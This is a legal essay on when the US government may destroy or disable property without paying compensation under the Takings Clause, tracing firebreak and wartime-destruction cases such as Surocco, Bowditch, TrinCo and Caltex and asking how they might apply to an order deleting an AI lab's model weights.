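# When the US government may destroy or disable dangerous property without paying for it, and whether that could cover an AI lab or its models

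## The duty to pay for taken property and the exceptions to it

The Takings Clause, part of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays the owner "just compensation." This is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking. The Clause binds the federal government directly and the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Officials have nonetheless burned, demolished and banned a good deal of private property without paying, and courts have often held that the government owed nothing.

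The duty to pay for taken property is older than the Constitution. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), Chief Justice Roberts traced it to Magna Carta, which barred the king's constables from taking corn without paying immediately, unless the seller agreed to wait. He also quoted an early commentator, St. George Tucker, who thought the Takings Clause was probably a response to the army often taking supplies without paying during the Revolutionary War.

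The usual statement of the Clause's purpose comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers had furnished materials to a builder of navy boats and held liens on the unfinished hulls, which let them claim against the hulls if the builder did not pay. The builder defaulted, and the government took title to ten hulls and the leftover materials. The liens became useless because nobody may enforce a lien against federal property. The Court held that the government had taken the liens and must pay whatever they had been worth. Justice Black wrote that the Clause exists to keep government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that in fairness belong to the public as a whole.

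That principle decides few cases by itself. Black conceded in the same opinion that not every destruction of property by the government is a taking, and that the line is hard to draw. It mattered to him that the government had destroyed the liens for its own advantage and had acquired the boats. Three dissenting justices thought the loss of the liens' value was not a taking. If the government deleted a company's AI model for everyone's safety, the company could invoke *Armstrong* with some force, since one owner would bear the loss for the public's benefit. But unlike in *Armstrong*, the government would not acquire any property.

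### How owners get paid

The most straightforward route to payment is formal condemnation, in which the government goes to court, admits that it is taking the property and accepts that it must pay. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Vann, 2023), a primer for Congress, gives the example of interstate highways. The Secretary of Transportation may condemn land for a road if a state asks, cannot get the land itself in time, and agrees to cover part of the cost. The government files a petition and a declaration of taking, and may take possession once the declaration is filed. The two sides then argue mostly about the price, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. That price leaves out most knock-on losses, but when the government occupied a laundry during the Second World War, it had to pay for the customers the business lost.

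If the government has not offered to pay, the owner has to sue, in what is called an inverse condemnation suit. Claims against the federal government normally go to the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act, with appeals to the Federal Circuit. As Vann explains, the Court of Federal Claims awards money and generally does not order the government to stop what it is doing. An AI lab suing there over deleted weights would be suing for the value of the weights.

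Owners who sue do best when the government has physically appropriated their property. In *Horne*, a 1937 statute meant to stabilize farm markets allowed a federal committee to require raisin growers to hand over part of their crop without payment. The committee required 47 percent one year and 30 percent the next. The Horne family refused and turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court sided with the family. Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes a car, just as when it takes a home. The Court held that the transfer of raisins to the government was a per se taking, which means it counted as a taking without any weighing of other factors.

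The Hornes conceded that the government could have banned the sale of raisins without committing a per se taking, so the government found it strange that they objected to a program that might at least return them some money. Roberts answered that a ban and a seizure may cost the owner the same, but that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends." How the government acts against a dangerous technology can therefore matter as much as how much the owner loses.

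*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) applied the per se rule to access to land. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held, 6 to 3, that the 46-year-old regulation was a physical taking (Tovar Jensen, *U.S. Supreme Court Says Regulation Granting Unions Access to Private Farms*), even though the state had only let others enter the land and had not occupied it itself.

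Owners are less likely to be compensated when the government only restricts how they use their property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about limits on shorefront land, the Court held that a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already barred the use. It is doubtful how far this rule helps owners of anything other than land. In *Horne*, Roberts did not overturn an earlier warning that owners of movable goods should expect that new regulation may make their property worthless.

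Most restrictions destroy only part of a property's value, and courts judge them with a balancing test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a 55-story office tower on top of it, and a developer had promised at least $3 million a year once the tower was finished. The city's landmarks commission refused permission. The Court considered how much the refusal cost the owner, how far it upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's act. On the last factor, a physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a general program that spreads benefits and burdens.

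The owner lost because the terminal still worked as a station and could earn a reasonable return, and because the owner could transfer some of its unused building rights to other lots nearby. A loss in value is not enough on its own to win a claim of this kind, and the Court cited earlier rulings that denied payment to owners whose property had lost 75 and 87.5 percent of its value. The Court also considered the parcel as a whole, rather than treating the air above the terminal as a separate piece of property that the city had taken entirely. A lab that lost one model but kept the rest of its business would probably face the same argument.

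### Eminent domain, the police power and background principles

These tests build on an old distinction between eminent domain and the police power. Eminent domain is the power to acquire private property for public use by paying for it. The police power is the power to regulate for health, safety and order. States have a general police power, while the federal government must use powers listed in the Constitution, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. A state uses eminent domain when it takes a farmer's field to build a road. If it instead forbids the farmer to store explosives in the field, it uses the police power and expects to pay nothing.

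For decades, whether the government had to pay depended mostly on which power it used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, the Court between 1870 and 1922 applied the Takings Clause only to appropriations and physical invasions. It tested regulations by other standards, such as whether they fell within a state's police power, and generally upheld them. In a 1922 case about coal mining, it held that a regulation that "goes too far" is also a taking. This decision introduced the regulatory taking, a restriction so severe that the law treats it as a taking even though the owner keeps possession.

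The older distinction survives. *Penn Central* contrasts a long line of safety and land-use rules that required no compensation with cases in which the government had acquired a resource for its own purposes. In one of those cases, low-flying government planes had made a chicken farm unusable, and the Court ordered payment because the government had gone beyond destroying property and was using part of it as a flight path. A current proposal for AI companies would also involve acquisition. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to reclaim the wealth that AI firms have built on other people's work, and Ilya Somin, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), objected on Takings Clause grounds. Sanders's plan would transfer the value to new owners, whereas an order to delete a model would leave nobody holding the model.

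Since *Cedar Point*, the Court first presumes that any appropriation the government authorizes is a taking, then asks whether a "background principle" excuses payment, according to *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"* (Merrill 2025). Background principles are limits that existing property and nuisance law already place on an owner's title, so enforcing one takes away no right the owner ever had. The Court's list includes the abatement of nuisances (ending a harmful use, if necessary by destroying the thing that causes it), entry in an emergency, and entry to make an arrest or a lawful search. The Court also treats safety inspections as a fair condition of a permit to do something risky.

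Merrill objects that the list of exceptions rests on precedent and convention and has no clear limit. He thinks the words "public use" supply a better test. He quotes the law professor Daniel Farber, who expects the longer list to hurt more landowners than the ruling on physical intrusions will help. An owner whose property the government has destroyed may now find it easier to prove that the property was "taken" than to show that no exception applies.

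Governments rely on three grounds when they refuse to pay for property they have destroyed:

- **Public necessity:** the common-law privilege to destroy property in an emergency to save the community from a greater and imminent harm. The standard case is a house in the path of a city fire.
- **Destruction in war:** the demolition of property to keep it out of enemy hands.
- **Prevention of harm by the owner's use:** the banning or destruction of property that is itself the source of danger, such as adulterated food. Much of this ground rests on the law of public nuisance, which covers uses that unreasonably harm the health, safety or rights of the public.

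Merrill groups all of these under harm prevention, which is accurate but combines two different justifications. Only the emergency justifies pulling down a house in the path of a fire, since the house is otherwise harmless. Bad meat is dangerous in itself, and its owner never had a right to sell it. A government that deletes an AI model might offer either justification, and it would have to prove different facts for each.

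### What an AI lab owns

A lab's most valuable possession is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes them as the compact result of months of engineering, curated data and computing budgets, and as the whole product for many companies. The weights are files on drives, and *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) points out that they stay the same from one use to the next unless someone retrains the model. A lab may hold many copies, some on rented chips in other companies' data centers. It also has servers, premises, source code, datasets, and trade secrets about how it trains its models.

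The law protects these things unevenly. Copyright covers source code, which programmers write, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that it may well not cover weights, because a training process sets them and they have no human author. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, finds that trade secret law is often the only protection AI companies have. That protection is some help to them here, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are private property under the Clause. The case concerned data that pesticide makers had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Court also allowed the agency to demand such data as a condition of a license to sell dangerous chemicals. Roberts refused to extend that reasoning to the Hornes' raisins, which he called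 "a healthy snack." Lawyers defending an AI licensing scheme would therefore want to argue that a model is a dangerous product, as a pesticide is.

Trade secrecy ends with publication, so a developer that has released its weights has a weaker claim than one that has kept them secret. It could rely on its license terms instead, but open-source licenses are fundamentally copyright licenses, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes, and copyright may not cover weights. Even the status of patents under the Takings Clause is "surprisingly unsettled," according to Dolbow's work on patent owners' takings claims. Whether weights are constitutional "property" is also unsettled, and the rest of this analysis assumes that they are.

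Whether the government must pay depends as much on what it does to the weights as on what kind of property they are. If agents carry off the servers, or copy the weights for official use, the case resembles *Horne*, because the government now has something that belonged to the lab. An order to switch a model off, or not to run it, leaves the files where they were. *Horne* discusses a similar earlier case, in which a law barred owners from selling certain artifacts but let them keep the objects or give them away. The Court found no taking, partly because the law did not compel anyone to surrender the artifacts. A lab ordered to shut down a model or temporarily close its premises would probably have to argue its case under the *Penn Central* factors.

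Deletion fits neither pattern well. The lab keeps the drives but, if the order reaches every copy, loses everything of value on them, and the government does not get the model. The lab could invoke the total-loss rule, but judges disagree about whether it extends beyond land. Musser describes a federal appeals case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which two judges struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One thought the law had wiped out the trade secrets entirely, while the other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land and reached the same result through *Penn Central*.

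There is little direct legal authority on whether the government could close an AI lab or delete its weights without paying. *TakeTok*, an article on the federal ban of TikTok, notes that challengers fought earlier bans on software exports under the Free Speech and Due Process Clauses, so courts have said little about whether the government must pay when it bans software for national security reasons. Any answer has to rely largely on analogies to cases about other kinds of property, some of the oldest of which involve fire.

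## Houses destroyed to stop a fire: the rule of public necessity

The privilege to pull down a house in the path of a fire comes from English common law, and lawyers usually trace it to the Saltpetre Case of 1606. The judges in that case considered the king's right to obtain saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder. Sir Edward Coke's report of the case mentions fires only as an illustration: to save a city, "a house shall be plucked down, if the next be on fire." In 1844, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted that line in *Taylor v. Inhabitants of Plymouth* as an example of a wider principle, that people may do whatever the immediate safety of the public requires. The principle protected the person who pulled the house down from being sued. Whether the public should then pay the owner was a separate question, which the English judges did not have to decide.

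American courts took up the rule soon after independence. *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, concerned goods lost in war. After Congress learned that the British army meant to occupy Philadelphia, officials moved provisions, including Sparhawk's, out of the city. The British captured some of his goods anyway, and he asked the state to pay for them. Pennsylvania's attorney general warned that no nation could afford to pay if every such owner had a claim. The court refused payment, citing the Great Fire of London in 1666. It said the Lord Mayor would not order the demolition of forty wooden houses because he feared their owners would sue him, and that half the city burned.

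Judges and textbook writers have repeated the story ever since, but it may be wrong. *Emergency Takings* (Lee, 2015), a law professor's critique of the whole exception, cites another scholar, Derek Muller, who disputes the story. According to Muller, Samuel Pepys's diary shows the mayor pulling houses down, and starting earlier would not have saved the city.

### Surocco, Dunbar and Bowditch

The leading American case arose from a fire in San Francisco on December 24, 1849. John Geary, the city's alcalde, or chief magistrate, blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store to stop the flames. Surocco and his fellow plaintiffs were carrying out their goods at the time and could have saved more, perhaps all, if Geary had let them continue. They sued him personally for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500.

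In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California denied the owners any payment. Chief Justice Murray found that the house would have burned anyway, since the fire reached the site within minutes. He also refused payment for the goods that the owners could have carried to safety, because demolition would often come too late if officials had to wait for people to empty their buildings. The owners pointed to the constitutional ban on taking property for public use without compensation. Murray answered that Geary had acted for the benefit of the city and individuals in it, and had not exercised the state's power of eminent domain. He hoped that the legislature would provide for compensation in future.

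Another victim of the same fire, Dunbar, had already sued the city. He lost in the California Supreme Court (*Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco*, 1850), even though referees found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed his building. The court held that the city was not answerable for what its officials had done, because no law authorized its council to destroy buildings. It knew of only one American decision, from Georgia the year before, that seemed to make a city pay without an express statute. An owner in San Francisco whose house was destroyed to stop a fire therefore had nobody to sue, since necessity protected the official and the city was not liable for acts its officials had no authority to take.

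Boston did have a statute that promised payment, but on strict conditions. During the great fire of November 9 and 10, 1872, the city's fire engineers demolished a building that was not yet burning, which stopped the fire there. Charles Hall, who leased part of the building, lost fixtures, merchandise and tools. He went bankrupt, and Bowditch, who was in charge of his estate, sued the city. The U.S. Supreme Court denied the claim in *Bowditch v. Boston* in April 1880. Under the statute and a city ordinance, Boston had to pay only if at least three engineers, including the chief if he was there, had jointly ordered the demolition. Bowditch could not show a joint order. If he had, he might have recovered under the statute no matter how urgent the fire was.

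The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the owner had no claim apart from the statute because, at common law, anyone could destroy property when actually necessary to stop a fire, without owing the owner anything. The Court was describing the law that applied in Massachusetts. The Takings Clause did not apply, because the Court did not require states to pay just compensation until 1897.

More than a century later, the remark entered takings law through *Lucas*, the 1992 case about shorefront land. As Merrill recounts, the Supreme Court quoted *Bowditch* in a footnote about the background principles that excuse the government from paying. The Court had already relied on the common-law tradition when it refused compensation for oil terminals that the army blew up in Manila, and a federal appeals court has since applied that tradition to a house that police wrecked, in *Baker v. City of McKinney*.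 The footnote is binding law or close to it, but the old cases give it less support than it suggests. *Surocco* was about an official's personal liability, *Dunbar* was decided on a city's lack of powers, and *Bowditch* was decided on the absence of a required order.

### What the government has to prove

Fire crews rarely blow up city blocks now, but they still burn private forest to make firebreaks. In the summer of 2008, a group of wildfires called the Iron Complex burned in and around California's Shasta-Trinity National Forest. The U.S. Forest Service lit fires on and beside five private properties to burn timber that might have fed the wildfires. The owners, TrinCo Investment Company and a family trust, alleged that the Service had destroyed 1,782 acres of saleable timber worth about $6.6 million, and that the wildfires would never have reached their land. The Court of Federal Claims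 dismissed the suit, reasoning that necessity excuses anything the government does to fight a fire.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit revived the owners' suit in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013). At that early stage the judges had to accept the owners' allegations as true, and those allegations made it plausible that the Service had not needed to burn so much of their land. Only about 2 percent of the 2.1-million-acre forest was on fire at the time. The court held that necessity requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger, and a response that is actually necessary. It stressed that necessity is a defense, which the government must establish. The judges also questioned why the Service had burned these trees and not others, including the government's own. They thought it would be remarkable to excuse payment if the government "could just as easily solve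 the problem by taking its own."

That remark suggests that the government must also show that it had no adequate lesser measure. When the case returned to the trial court, in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Trin-Co Investment Company v. United States* (2017), the owners argued that destroying private property is necessary only when no other course is feasible. Judge Bush rejected this rule as an outlier. She pointed out that if fire crews had several options and all of them meant burning somebody's land, the owners' rule would make the government pay no matter which it chose. She required only a reasonable response to the danger. An easy and harmless alternative would still count against the government, because ignoring one may be unreasonable, but the government does not have to prove that it picked the least destructive option available.

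She still refused to rule for the government without a trial. The governor of California and the President had both declared emergencies, and people had died fighting the fires. In her view, these facts did not settle whether there was an emergency and an imminent danger at each of the five properties when the Service burned it. The two sides disagreed about how dry and how steep the land was, and about whether the Service had burned private timber to save money. If courts applied the same approach to an AI model, a presidential declaration that the model had created an emergency would presumably not settle whether there was one.

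The person at the scene decides first whether destruction is necessary, and a court may review that decision afterward. Murray wrote in *Surocco* that people must act on their own view of the danger, since an owner who hopes to save his house is a poor judge of whether it must be destroyed. But he added that anyone who destroys a building without actual or apparent necessity is liable for trespass. *American Print Works v Lawrence*, an 1847 New Jersey case about the New York mayor's demolitions, set a stricter rule for private citizens, who had to pay if they were mistaken about the necessity. The court also held that a legislature could name officers and make their judgment conclusive.

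Judges now avoid hindsight when they review these decisions. The court in *Bush* adopted the approach of *Brewer v. State*, a 2014 Alaska case about another wildfire, and asked whether the response was reasonable given what the fire crews knew at the time. The government can therefore win even if the wildfire later dies out by itself, and can lose if it burned land recklessly but the burn happened to turn out well.

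### Property that would have burned anyway

Officials fighting a city fire usually pull down the house next in the fire's path, which may be past saving. In that case, it seems fair to pay the owner little or nothing. Lee agrees, arguing that the owner can claim only the value of the time the house had left, which is almost nothing if it would have burned within minutes. He rejects another explanation, that the fire caused the loss rather than the government, because the government did destroy the house.

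The reasoning extends to houses that are only in danger of burning. Suppose officials demolish two houses to stop a fire, and each would normally sell for $500,000. The first had a 95 percent chance of burning, so its owner had a 5 percent chance of keeping a $500,000 house, which is worth $25,000 on average. The second had a 10 percent chance of burning, so it was still worth $450,000. If the government pays neither owner, the demolition costs the first $25,000 and the second $450,000.

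This explains why Surocco got nothing for his building. It also fits *Taylor*, where a house was already burning in more than one place when the town's firewards ordered it demolished. A Massachusetts statute promised compensation for demolished buildings, but the state's Supreme Judicial Court held that it did not cover a house that nobody could have saved. The court kept this exception narrow. An owner could still claim compensation if the house was only in danger, however imminent, or if the roof had caught a spark that someone could easily put out. Under that statute, the owner of the 95 percent house would probably have been paid.

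Other refusals to pay did not depend on whether the fire would have destroyed the property anyway. Surocco's goods were not doomed, since he was in the middle of saving them. The referees in *Dunbar* found that the building might have survived. In *Bowditch*, the claim failed because of who had given the order, and it would have failed even if the building had stood a good chance of surviving. Courts that cite these cases for a general rule against paying are therefore relying partly on cases in which the owner lost something of real value.

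Wildfires make the question harder because crews often burn a strip of land well ahead of the flames, where the danger to any one property is less certain. Recent case law has nonetheless strengthened the government's argument that the property would have burned anyway. In *McDonough Family Land, LP v. United States* (2025), in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, the owners of two Montana ranches sought payment for grass and timber that a federal fire crew had burned to contain the Alice Creek Fire of 2017. They lost at trial, and the judge did not rule on the necessity defense. Following Federal Circuit decisions about floods, she required the owners to prove that they would have lost less if the government had done nothing about the fire from start to finish.

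The ranches had tried to prove only that their land would have survived without the particular burns of early September. Their expert had not studied how the fire would have spread with no firefighting. They also relied on computer forecasts from late August that showed the fire was unlikely to reach them, but the judge gave these little weight because strong winds had since changed conditions. She noted that the crew's burning had helped save hunting lodges belonging to one of the ranches.

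The baseline a court uses to measure the owner's loss can decide the case. If helicopters and hand-dug lines have cut the risk to the second $500,000 house from 95 percent to 10 percent, and the crew then burns it to protect a town, the owner has lost $450,000 compared with the moment before the burn. But if the court compares the burn with what would have happened had nobody fought the fire, the owner would probably fail to prove any loss, because the house would almost certainly have burned anyway. That second baseline has some merit, since the owner benefited from the earlier firefighting, but so did the neighbors, whose houses the crew didn't burn. The government also gains because the court judges necessity by what the crew knew at the time but causation by what the weather did afterward.

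### Whether an emergency should excuse payment

Lee thinks that an emergency by itself should never cancel the government's duty to pay. He notes that the government already pays when it commandeers property for use in an emergency, and that an owner is no better off if officials destroy the property instead. His main argument is that the need to destroy a house does not make it necessary to leave the owner unpaid, though courts treat both as "necessity." A firebreak stops a fire equally well whether or not the owner is later paid.

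In his view, the government may pay less than full compensation only if a real obstacle prevents full payment. For example, records may have burned, so that nobody can tell who lost what, or the disaster may have left the government too poor to pay in full. A shortage of money would normally justify partial compensation rather than none, since a city that cannot afford the full value of a warehouse may still be able to pay a third of it.

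He also doubts that history supports the exception as firmly as courts assume. Many of the early suits were against officials personally, because until the late nineteenth century lawyers generally thought they could not sue the government directly for compensation. Bankrupting a mayor for saving a city would have been cruel and foolish, but that is no reason to spare the city, which can spread the cost among the taxpayers whose homes it saved. Some early judges also thought the government should pay. A New York court, in a case from the city's great fire of 1835, remarked that owners in this position would be entitled to compensation from the national government.

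The best reply, which the London story illustrates, is that officials who fear having to pay may act too late. A fire chief with ten minutes to decide should be thinking about the wind, not the city's budget. If a delay lets a whole district burn, even the owners whom a compensation rule was meant to protect may be worse off.

Lee accepts this reply for officials who would have to pay out of their own pockets, but thinks it is much weaker when the government pays. Economists usually defend compensation because it discourages governments from taking too much property. The reply depends on governments taking too little in an emergency, and Lee knows of no evidence that they would. Voters are likely to punish a mayor who lets the city burn, and a fire that destroys half the buildings also eliminates their tax revenue. A promise of compensation might even make officials act sooner, because they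 would know the demolition would not ruin the owner. He allows that the reply has some force after a catastrophe so large that the government could not afford full compensation.

Lee has the stronger argument, though neither side has much data. In 1835, New York's mayor ordered several warehouses demolished even though a statute provided for payment when officials destroyed buildings to make a firebreak. Accounts differ on how willingly he did so. The *TrinCo* owners accused the Forest Service of letting private timber burn because fighting the fire more directly would have cost more. If that was true, being able to use other people's trees without paying had encouraged the Service to burn too many of them.

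Other scholars share some of his unease. Saxer (2021), in *Necessity Exceptions to Takings*, argues against using necessity to avoid constitutional review of takings claims, and *Take in Case of Emergency* warns that courts and academics are stretching the doctrine to cover all kinds of social problems. But partial compensation remains a proposal. The Federal Circuit treats necessity as a complete defense, so an owner whose property the government had to destroy gets nothing, whatever the state of the public finances. Legislatures can be more generous, as Murray hoped they would be, but when Lee wrote, statutes in Arkansas, Florida and Texas paid for property commandeered in an emergency and excluded timber and other property destroyed to make a firebreak.

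## Oil terminals blown up in Manila: United States v. Caltex

In December 1941 the U.S. Army blew up three companies' oil terminals in Manila so that the Japanese could not use them. The Supreme Court denied the companies compensation in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). The decision extended the firebreak rule to war, and it is the leading American authority for the rule that the government may destroy valuable property to keep it from an enemy and not pay the owner.

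### The demolition at Pandacan

Caltex, Shell and Standard-Vacuum owned terminals in Manila's Pandacan district, with wharves, storage tanks, pipelines, pumps and warehouses. The Army had too little fuel storage of its own for a major war, so it planned to rely on the companies' stocks in an emergency. The companies cooperated by keeping certain amounts on hand.

News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila early on December 8, and Japanese planes attacked the Philippines the same day. On December 12 the Army stationed a control officer at the terminals. The Army requisitioned most of the fuel and let the companies sell the rest only to essential users, such as ambulances and the fire department. The companies' staff continued to run the terminals.

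On December 23 the commanding general ordered all troops on Luzon, the island where Manila is, to withdraw to the Bataan Peninsula. Two days later he declared Manila an open city, meaning that his forces would not defend it. His chief engineer wrote to each company that the Army was requisitioning its depot and would carry out any destruction. The companies were reluctant to destroy the depots themselves because they would soon have to answer to the Japanese for it.

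The Army commissioned an engineer from one of the companies as a first lieutenant and ordered him to prepare the demolition. He met the companies' representatives on December 27, while Japanese planes were bombing the area. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt for their terminal and stocks, and the Army gave them one in pencil. Army personnel finished destroying the terminals and the remaining fuel at 5:40 p.m. on December 31, as Japanese troops were entering the city.

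After the war, the government paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. It is hard to find a principle behind this distinction, because the Army had destroyed the last of the fuel in the same operation as the tanks that held it, and for the same reason.

### Why the Court of Claims ordered payment

The companies sued in the Court of Claims, which then heard most large compensation claims against the United States. In *Caltex (Philippines), Inc. v. United States* (1951), three of the court's five judges sided with them. Judge Howell, writing for the majority, first rejected the companies' argument that the Army had taken the terminals on December 12. He compared the Army's role in those weeks to that of Army meat inspectors who had controlled what a slaughterhouse did with its beef without taking the slaughterhouse.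 In his view, the Army took the terminals on December 27, and its only use of them after that was to destroy them.

Howell held that destroying them was still a public use. His court had ruled the same way in 1863 for a government contractor named Grant, who owned a flour mill and storehouses in Tucson, Arizona. Union forces had burned them as Confederate troops approached from Texas. The court thought that denying supplies to an enemy mattered almost as much as feeding one's own army, so the government had to pay for both. It followed this ruling in *Wiggins*, where the government had destroyed an American's gunpowder to keep it from Central American bandits.

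Howell admitted that his decision seemed to conflict with *Bowditch* and the firebreak rule. He answered that the old privilege belongs to individuals, whereas the federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the Constitution requires it to pay. He also argued that paying was fair, because the government spreads the cost of a war through general taxes and chooses by lottery which qualified men must fight. Taking the terminals without payment, he wrote, would be like imposing a tax on one named individual.

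Chief Judge Jones, joined by Judge Whitaker, dissented because he thought the terminals would have been destroyed anyway. If the Army had defended Manila, the fighting would have destroyed them, and otherwise the Japanese would have destroyed any they captured before giving them up. The battle to retake the city three years later left almost all of it in ruins. Jones was making the same argument as the judges who refused to pay for a house that was about to burn. Howell partly accepted it, allowing that the enemy's nearness might affect the damages. But the court had put off deciding how much to pay, and no judge ever decided how much the terminals were worth under that threat.

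The same judgment dealt with fuel on the island of Cebu, about 350 miles southeast of Manila. On December 8, 1941, an Army depot commander with authority to procure supplies took over all the companies' fuel there. The Army used it for four months, then destroyed what was left hours before the Japanese landed. The court ordered the government to pay Standard-Vacuum for the destroyed fuel, even though the Army had destroyed it to keep it from the enemy, because the Army had originally taken it for use. After the Supreme Court's reversal, the U.S. Court of Claims (1953) dismissed the claims for the Manila terminals but left the rest of the judgment in force, including the award for the Cebu fuel.

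### The Supreme Court's reversal

The Supreme Court ruled against the companies by seven votes to two on December 8, 1952. By then they had conceded that the Army had a right to destroy the terminals, and they no longer argued that it had seized them before December 27. They argued instead that their loss was very different from ordinary battle damage because, over the next few days, the Army had deliberately singled out their property, requisitioned it, controlled it, and destroyed it before withdrawing.

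Chief Justice Vinson thought these descriptions might be accurate but did not show that the government owed anything. The Army's deliberation amounted to a plan to deny the enemy any benefit from an area it was about to capture. The requisition was really an order to leave premises that the Army was going to demolish. During the days the Army controlled the site, its engineers laid charges and moved fuel out to the troops, and it never gained a working oil terminal.

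The companies' argument about timing also failed. If the Army had retreated first and destroyed the terminals afterward, Vinson wrote, the companies would certainly have had no claim. He saw no reason to treat them better because the Army had acted while it could still destroy the terminals thoroughly. This is convincing, since the companies' rule would have required the government to pay for a careful demolition but not for a later bombing raid. Vinson doubted that anyone in Manila had been thinking about such legal points, and he quoted the story of the London mayor in a footnote.

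The decision therefore depended mostly on the Army's purpose. The war had made the terminals a potential weapon for the invader, and the Army destroyed them and never meant to keep them for its own use.

### Bridges, wagons and steamboats

Vinson took his main principle from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Pacific Railroad* (1887). In October 1864 the Confederate general Sterling Price invaded Missouri and advanced toward St. Louis. The two armies destroyed thirteen of the railroad's bridges, some on the orders of the Union commander, General Rosecrans, who wanted to slow Price. The government later rebuilt four bridges for military reasons, for $181,548.89. After the war it owed the railroad $136,196.98 for carrying passengers and freight, and it tried to deduct the cost of rebuilding the bridges.

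The Court held that the railroad did not have to pay for bridges it had not ordered. Justice Field also discussed compensation for the old bridges, although the railroad was not asking for it. He wrote that a commander has a duty to burn bridges if that will delay the enemy, and that owners must bear the loss as a consequence of war. He made an exception for property that an army takes for its own service, such as ships or storehouses.

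Field's authorities only partly supported him. He quoted the jurist Vattel's *Law of Nations*, which denies compensation for accidental damage, such as the harm artillery does in retaking a town. But Vattel thought a state should pay when it deliberately destroys a person's crops or storehouses to keep them from the enemy, which is close to what happened at Pandacan.

Field also relied on the case of J. Milton Best, whose house stood about 150 yards from a Union fort in Paducah, Kentucky. Confederate sharpshooters had fired on the fort from the house, and the Union commander ordered it destroyed before they could return. Both houses of Congress voted to compensate Best, but the President vetoed the bill in 1872. He said any payment in such a case was "a matter of bounty rather than of strict legal right."

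The companies relied on two older Supreme Court cases. In one, *Mitchell v. Harmony*, a New York merchant named Harmony had set out to trade in Mexico before he knew of the war there. He followed the American army with its permission, but tried to leave when it prepared to march on the city of Chihuahua, about 300 miles away. Colonel Doniphan ordered Colonel Mitchell to make him stay. The army used Harmony's wagons and mules in battle and lost nearly all the mules. He had to abandon his goods, which the Mexican authorities confiscated. Harmony sued Mitchell personally, and the jury awarded him $90,806.44.

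The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1852. Chief Justice Taney held that an officer may seize private property only if the danger is immediate or the need urgent, judged by what the officer had reason to believe at the time. Wanting a distant expedition to succeed was not enough. Taney added that when an officer acts lawfully, the government must compensate the owner in full, even if the officer destroyed the property to keep it from the enemy. That remark favored the oil companies, but the government was not the defendant, and the army had used Harmony's property.

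The other case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Russell* (1871), arose from the Civil War. Army quartermasters cited "imperative military necessity" and ordered three private steamboats to carry government freight. The owner's crews ran the boats, and the army returned them afterward. The Court held that the government had impliedly promised to pay, and upheld an award of $41,355. Justice Clifford also said that the government must pay when an emergency forces it to destroy property, although none of the boats had been destroyed.

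Vinson acknowledged that these two opinions gave the companies some support, but noted that both concerned equipment the Army had taken for its own use. He admitted that Field's remarks on wartime destruction might also have gone further than the case required, but the Court adopted his remarks as law anyway. It noted that it had already relied on them in 1909, when it denied payment for a factory in Cuba that American soldiers had destroyed because they thought it contained infectious germs.

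Only two earlier decisions, *Grant* and *Wiggins*, were directly about destroying supplies to keep them from an enemy. Both had favored the owners, and Vinson discussed neither. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in a later case in 2005, that *Caltex* had left neither decision good law, and that seems right. In 1952 the Court was therefore choosing between two sets of broad remarks, and older precedent did not dictate its choice.

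### Douglas's dissent

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed that the Army could destroy the terminals but thought the Takings Clause required it to pay. In his view, the terminals were not a public nuisance, and the Army had destroyed them to help win the war, which made them as much a contribution to the war as the food and animals that armies requisition. When the government appropriates someone's property because it considers it essential to the war effort, he wrote, "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss." Black made much the same point eight years later in *Armstrong*.

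The majority had no good answer to the comparison with requisitioned supplies. Vinson himself wrote that the demolition had deprived the enemy of a valuable logistic weapon. If the Army benefits from an oil tank whether it uses the tank or blows it up, the owner's right to payment should not depend on which it does. The best reason for treating the companies differently, which Jones gave, is that they were about to lose the terminals anyway. But that is a reason to pay less than full value rather than nothing, as it is with a house in the path of a fire.

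Douglas's rule would be difficult to apply to damage done in battle. A gunner who shells a house because enemy soldiers are inside has also chosen to destroy it for the war effort, and few people think the government owes the owner for that. Vattel feared that a state that paid for all such damage would soon exhaust its finances. Courts would have needed to separate planned demolitions from the general destruction of a campaign. Vattel's distinction between deliberate precautions and accidents would have been a reasonable start, and under it the terminals' owners would have been paid.

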